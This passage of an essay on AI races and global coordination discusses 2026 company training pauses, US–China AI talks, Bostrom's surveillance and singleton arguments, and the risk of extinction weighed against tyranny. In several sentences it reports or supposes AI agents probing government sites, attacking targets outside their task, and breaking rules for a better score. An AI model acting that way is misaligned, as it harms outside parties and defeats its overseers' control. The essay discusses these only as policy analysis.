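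The race model doesn't assume that AI will seek power. The disaster in the model could just as well be an engineered pandemic that people start with AI's help. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's arguments could still want developers to agree on safeguards against misuse.

### Promises and checks in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race model predicts this, since a team with a small lead could lose it by being cautious.

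Later in the year, companies did pause training. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Both companies were reacting mainly to failures of their own systems, and neither made its pause depend on what its rivals did. The pauses therefore show that companies will accept short delays to fix problems that have already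 embarrassed them, but not that any company would accept a long delay while its competitors carried on.

Amodei asked for more in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that step, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The other two steps, which would require rivals to slow down together, remained proposals.

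On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The United States and China have agreed mostly to talk. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes",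 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Six days later the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

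Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Both accounts appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and neither mentions inspections or limits on training. On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). He and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes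 linger*).

| Step | What it promises | Legally binding? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Independent scrutiny | No | A lot, if the companies give the evaluators full access |
| Companies' pauses | Less training, or a delayed release | No | Whether a model is on sale, but hardly whether training has stopped |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | No | Whether the controls exist, if the auditor reports publicly |
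| US–China incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | No known penalty for silence | Warnings that arrive, but not incidents that the other side hides |
| Shenzhen understanding | People take part in military decisions | No published text | Almost nothing |
| American chip restrictions | Less Chinese access to advanced chips | Yes, in American law | Some sales and remote accounts |

The only binding measure in the table restrains one rival for the other's benefit. Governments have avoided the commitments that would require the greatest sacrifices, which are also the ones from which each side would learn most about the other's intentions.

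Trump's view of the race weakens his case against slowing down. He told reporters in September that the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. In the race model, a team with a large lead can be careful and still win. If he was right, Washington could require all American companies to spend six more months on safety without China's agreement, and they would still be ahead. If Scher and colleagues were right that the lead was only about six months, the same delay would erase it. American companies are also racing each other, but a national law could slow them all equally.

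### How to tell which is scarcer

OpenAI's September pause could serve as an experiment if independent evaluators ran the same tests before and after it. Suppose a model attacks targets outside its task in 29% of runs before a pause of several months and in 2% afterwards. Developers could then make large improvements with a little more time, and the main question would be whether their rivals would also wait. If the rate only fell to 25%, an agreement to wait a few months would achieve little, because developers would lack knowledge more than agreement.

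The way companies treat a proven safeguard would also help show whether they lack knowledge or agreement. If evaluators confirm that a new method works and companies adopt it within weeks, even though it makes their systems slightly slower, then they had lacked the method. If they leave it out and a competitor's release date appears in their internal records, they lack an agreement. Those records are usually secret, which is a good reason to want evaluators inside the companies.

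The best sign of cooperation between governments would be a concession that puts the government making it at a disadvantage. China might let foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre, or the United States might report a serious incident before journalists discovered it. If both governments accepted inspections but their scientists couldn't say what level of capability to forbid, the obstacle would be a lack of knowledge. It would be a lack of agreement if the scientists agreed on a limit and the governments refused to adopt it.

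Thorstad's doubts would gain support if much more capable agents kept to their tasks without special safeguards, even when breaking the rules would earn them a better score. In that case, humanity could survive the risk of runaway AI without more agreement or alignment research.

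## What strong global coordination could cost

Counting chips in a data centre intrudes on few people, but stopping a lone attacker might require watching everybody. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if creating it saved humanity from extinction.

### Watching everyone

In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. He calculated that watching everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

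Bostrom also imagined that after losing a few great cities, people might accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocents for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a very accurate system for identifying plotters. If one person in a million were a plotter, or about 8,000 in all, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people would flag 80 million of them, or 10,000 for each plotter. To reduce that to a hundred, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

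The system would also have to catch almost every plotter. If any one of the 8,000 could kill everyone, and the system's misses were independent, a 90% chance of stopping them all would require the chance of missing each plotter to be no more than about 1 in 76,000. Surveillance would therefore be more useful against a weapon that takes months and visible equipment to make than against one that can be made in an afternoon.

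Stronger government control at home would do less to restrain states. Bostrom warned that it could make wars between them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively.

He did not recommend building this system. He counted the protection it could give as a reason for developing stronger policing and global governance, but did not say whether that reason outweighs the dangers. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Even a critical forum essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, describes his argument as "pro-tanto", meaning it is one consideration to weigh against others. He favours milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to buy their own machine.

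This defence of Bostrom is fair, but he did more than describe a thought experiment. He suggested that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, because a warning might come only hours before an attack. He admitted that this might make oppression more likely, and a government that wanted the system for other reasons would already have it.

### A single highest decision-maker

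In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It might be a democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a set of effectively enforced global norms. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

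A singleton powerful enough to hold every state to an agreement would also be almost impossible to remove if it turned out to be bad. Bostrom acknowledged this in his later paper, describing world government as a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks such a regime could last much longer than past tyrannies. He wrote on the economics blog Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

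Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which Assadi quotes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that a world government would have no neighbours to show its people or its leaders a better way to live. Caplan added that such a government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes would threaten it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that people who suffered under a world government's policies could not escape by moving abroad.

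Caplan's own examples suggest that foreign rivals are only part of the explanation. Both the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after a dictator died, and a world tyranny would also have to replace its leaders. But Assadi notes that life extension could keep leaders in office indefinitely, and that advanced AI systems, which do not age, could preserve a government's aims.

In a passage he reproduced on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork. He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring about something worse.

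### Who corrects a worldwide mistake?

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Ladish about extinction, worries about decay as well as tyranny. According to Assadi, he has pointed out that organisms, legal systems, software and companies all seem to "rot" with age. A new company can replace a rotten one, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it. The problem could arise even without a formal world government. Hanson has suggested that national elites may gradually merge into one global elite, and Assadi observes that very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning.

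Suppose ten countries each have an independent 30% chance of choosing a bad policy. The chance that all ten choose it is about six in a million, so at least one will almost certainly choose a better policy that the others can copy. If one authority chooses for everybody, the chance that the whole world gets the bad policy is 30%.

The comparison reverses if the bad policy is letting a laboratory release a pathogen that kills everyone, because one mistake is then enough. The chance that at least one of the ten countries makes that mistake is 97%, compared with 30% for the single authority. Hanson's argument is therefore strong for schools, taxes and most medicine, where countries can survive a mistake and learn from their neighbours, but much weaker for the few decisions where a single error would be final. Bostrom wanted global governance for those decisions, and he wrote that his argument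 was no reason to make states cooperate on a host of other issues.

### Fear and emergency powers

A central worry in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is that governments may misuse the fear of extinction long before anyone creates a singleton. Cremer and Kemp both worked at leading centres for the study of existential risk, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the authorities to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, and it supported much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The country had already responded to the nuclear threat by giving the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons,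 and by keeping far more secrets from the public. Cremer and Kemp argue that a government could justify almost anything if people believe the threat is extinction.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that such measures work. They cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and governments may use more emergency powers when their relief services are failing. Their stronger point is that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that would run a surveillance system are often the ones developing the dangerous technologies.

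Their alternative is to let ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks to take, and to seek wider public approval for any resulting policy. They expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes than a small circle of experts, and voters to reject measures that could kill a large share of them. They would also consider banning some technologies outright. Their precedent is the 1976 convention against weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

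The public may be less cautious than Cremer and Kemp hope. They cite surveys showing little support for using nuclear weapons, but most Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey said they would approve of a nuclear strike on Iran. A citizens' assembly also has no power over a dictatorship. And a worldwide ban would itself require strong coordination, including some way to catch violators, though of a less dangerous kind, since inspectors would watch laboratories and factories instead of everybody.

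### Narrow agreements and the risks of doing nothing

Most current proposals are far more limited than Bostrom's. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build a bomb, but it cannot use force against them. Limits on computing for AI would mainly affect large data centres, and DNA screening would affect suppliers and their customers, so neither would require cameras in people's homes.

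Some agreements also work without any authority above the members. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, then each moved along by one every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers watched for violations and enforced the rules themselves. Assadi takes the case from Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources. The fishers could easily see somebody in the wrong place, but a secret laboratory is much harder to detect.

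Better inspection methods could help by revealing only what the other side needs to know. An inspector might check a warhead with a device that shows only whether it is real, so that the warhead's design stays secret. But both sides have to trust the device. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking code that would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. A government could use such code to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its warheads.

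A measure can stay narrow only while the dangerous thing is rare, bulky or expensive. If anyone could train a dangerous AI system on a home computer, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough, and governments would have to choose between accepting the danger and watching far more people. This is the most serious weakness in the reply, because technology usually gets cheaper.

Failing to act could also cost people their freedom. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained that people who study catastrophes have a libertarian bias and pay too little attention to the risks of anarchy. Cremer and Kemp's example of the Patriot Act partly supports him. It followed an attack that killed about 3,000 people, and an engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would probably bring much harsher laws. Legislators who agree on modest controls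 before a disaster have time to include limits and courts to enforce them, but afterward they may have neither the time nor the desire to do so.

### Competition can also take away choices

Leaving states and companies to compete doesn't guarantee that people will keep control of their future. Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

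The spread of farming is his main historical example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Something similar might happen if digital minds came to do most of the world's work. Those that worked hardest and copied themselves most would multiply, whether or not anyone wanted that.

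Assadi identifies three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among independent states, or a defensive advantage so large that a community could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of them, its probability is at least

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier remedies are also missing. If someone gives each a probability of 70%, the result is about 34%. To get below 1%, they would need to be confident that the remedies will appear. With 20% for each, the result is 0.8%. These figures also assume that humanity does not go extinct first.

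This is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition automatically preserves freedom, but it is a weaker guide to decisions this century. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. He also takes Caplan's warning seriously and suggests it may be better to promote coordination among states than a world government.

### Weighing extinction against tyranny

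Suppose an arrangement would cut the chance of extinction this century from 5% to 2%, but add a 2% chance of permanent tyranny. The numbers are invented. Count extinction as a loss of 1 and permanent tyranny as a loss of *b*. The expected loss is 0.05 without the arrangement and 0.02 + 0.02*b* with it, so the arrangement is worth having only if

0.02 + 0.02*b* < 0.05,

which means that *b* must be less than 1.5. In general, *b* has to be smaller than the extinction risk removed divided by the tyranny risk added.

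| Invented case | Chance of extinction | Tyranny risk added | Worth having if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% → 2% | 2 points | 1.5 times as bad as extinction |
| Smaller danger to begin with | 1% → 0.4% | 2 points | 0.3 times as bad |
| World government that is easy to capture | 5% → 2% | 10 points | 0.3 times as bad |
| Original example, but it also prevents disasters that would bring a 1% chance of tyranny | 5% → 2% | 1 point overall | 3 times as bad |
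| Narrow inspections | 5% → 4.5% | 0.05 points | 10 times as bad |

The second row uses the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and reduces it by the same proportion as the first row. Someone who shares their view of the danger should therefore be much more reluctant to accept a powerful world authority. As for the third row, a writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, guessed that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of creating a world government was "far less than 50%". A 10% chance would fit that guess, but it would already be too high for anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is even a third as bad as extinction.

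Narrow inspections pass the test most easily, but the original arrangement is sometimes better. If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, the original arrangement reduces the expected loss by 1 percentage point, while inspections reduce it by only 0.45 percentage points. Inspections are better if tyranny is more than about 1.3 times as bad as extinction.

The value of *b* depends partly on whose lives count. Most people alive today would probably survive a tyranny, so someone who cares mainly about them may put *b* well below 1. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would put it closer to 1, because either outcome could ruin almost everything they care about. If most lives under the regime were too miserable to be worth living, *b* would be above 1. Caplan has written that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

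More research could improve the estimates of risk, but it can't settle how bad a tyranny would be compared with extinction. Experts have no special authority on that question because it is a judgement about values. This is the best reason to accept Cremer and Kemp's demand that the public have a say.
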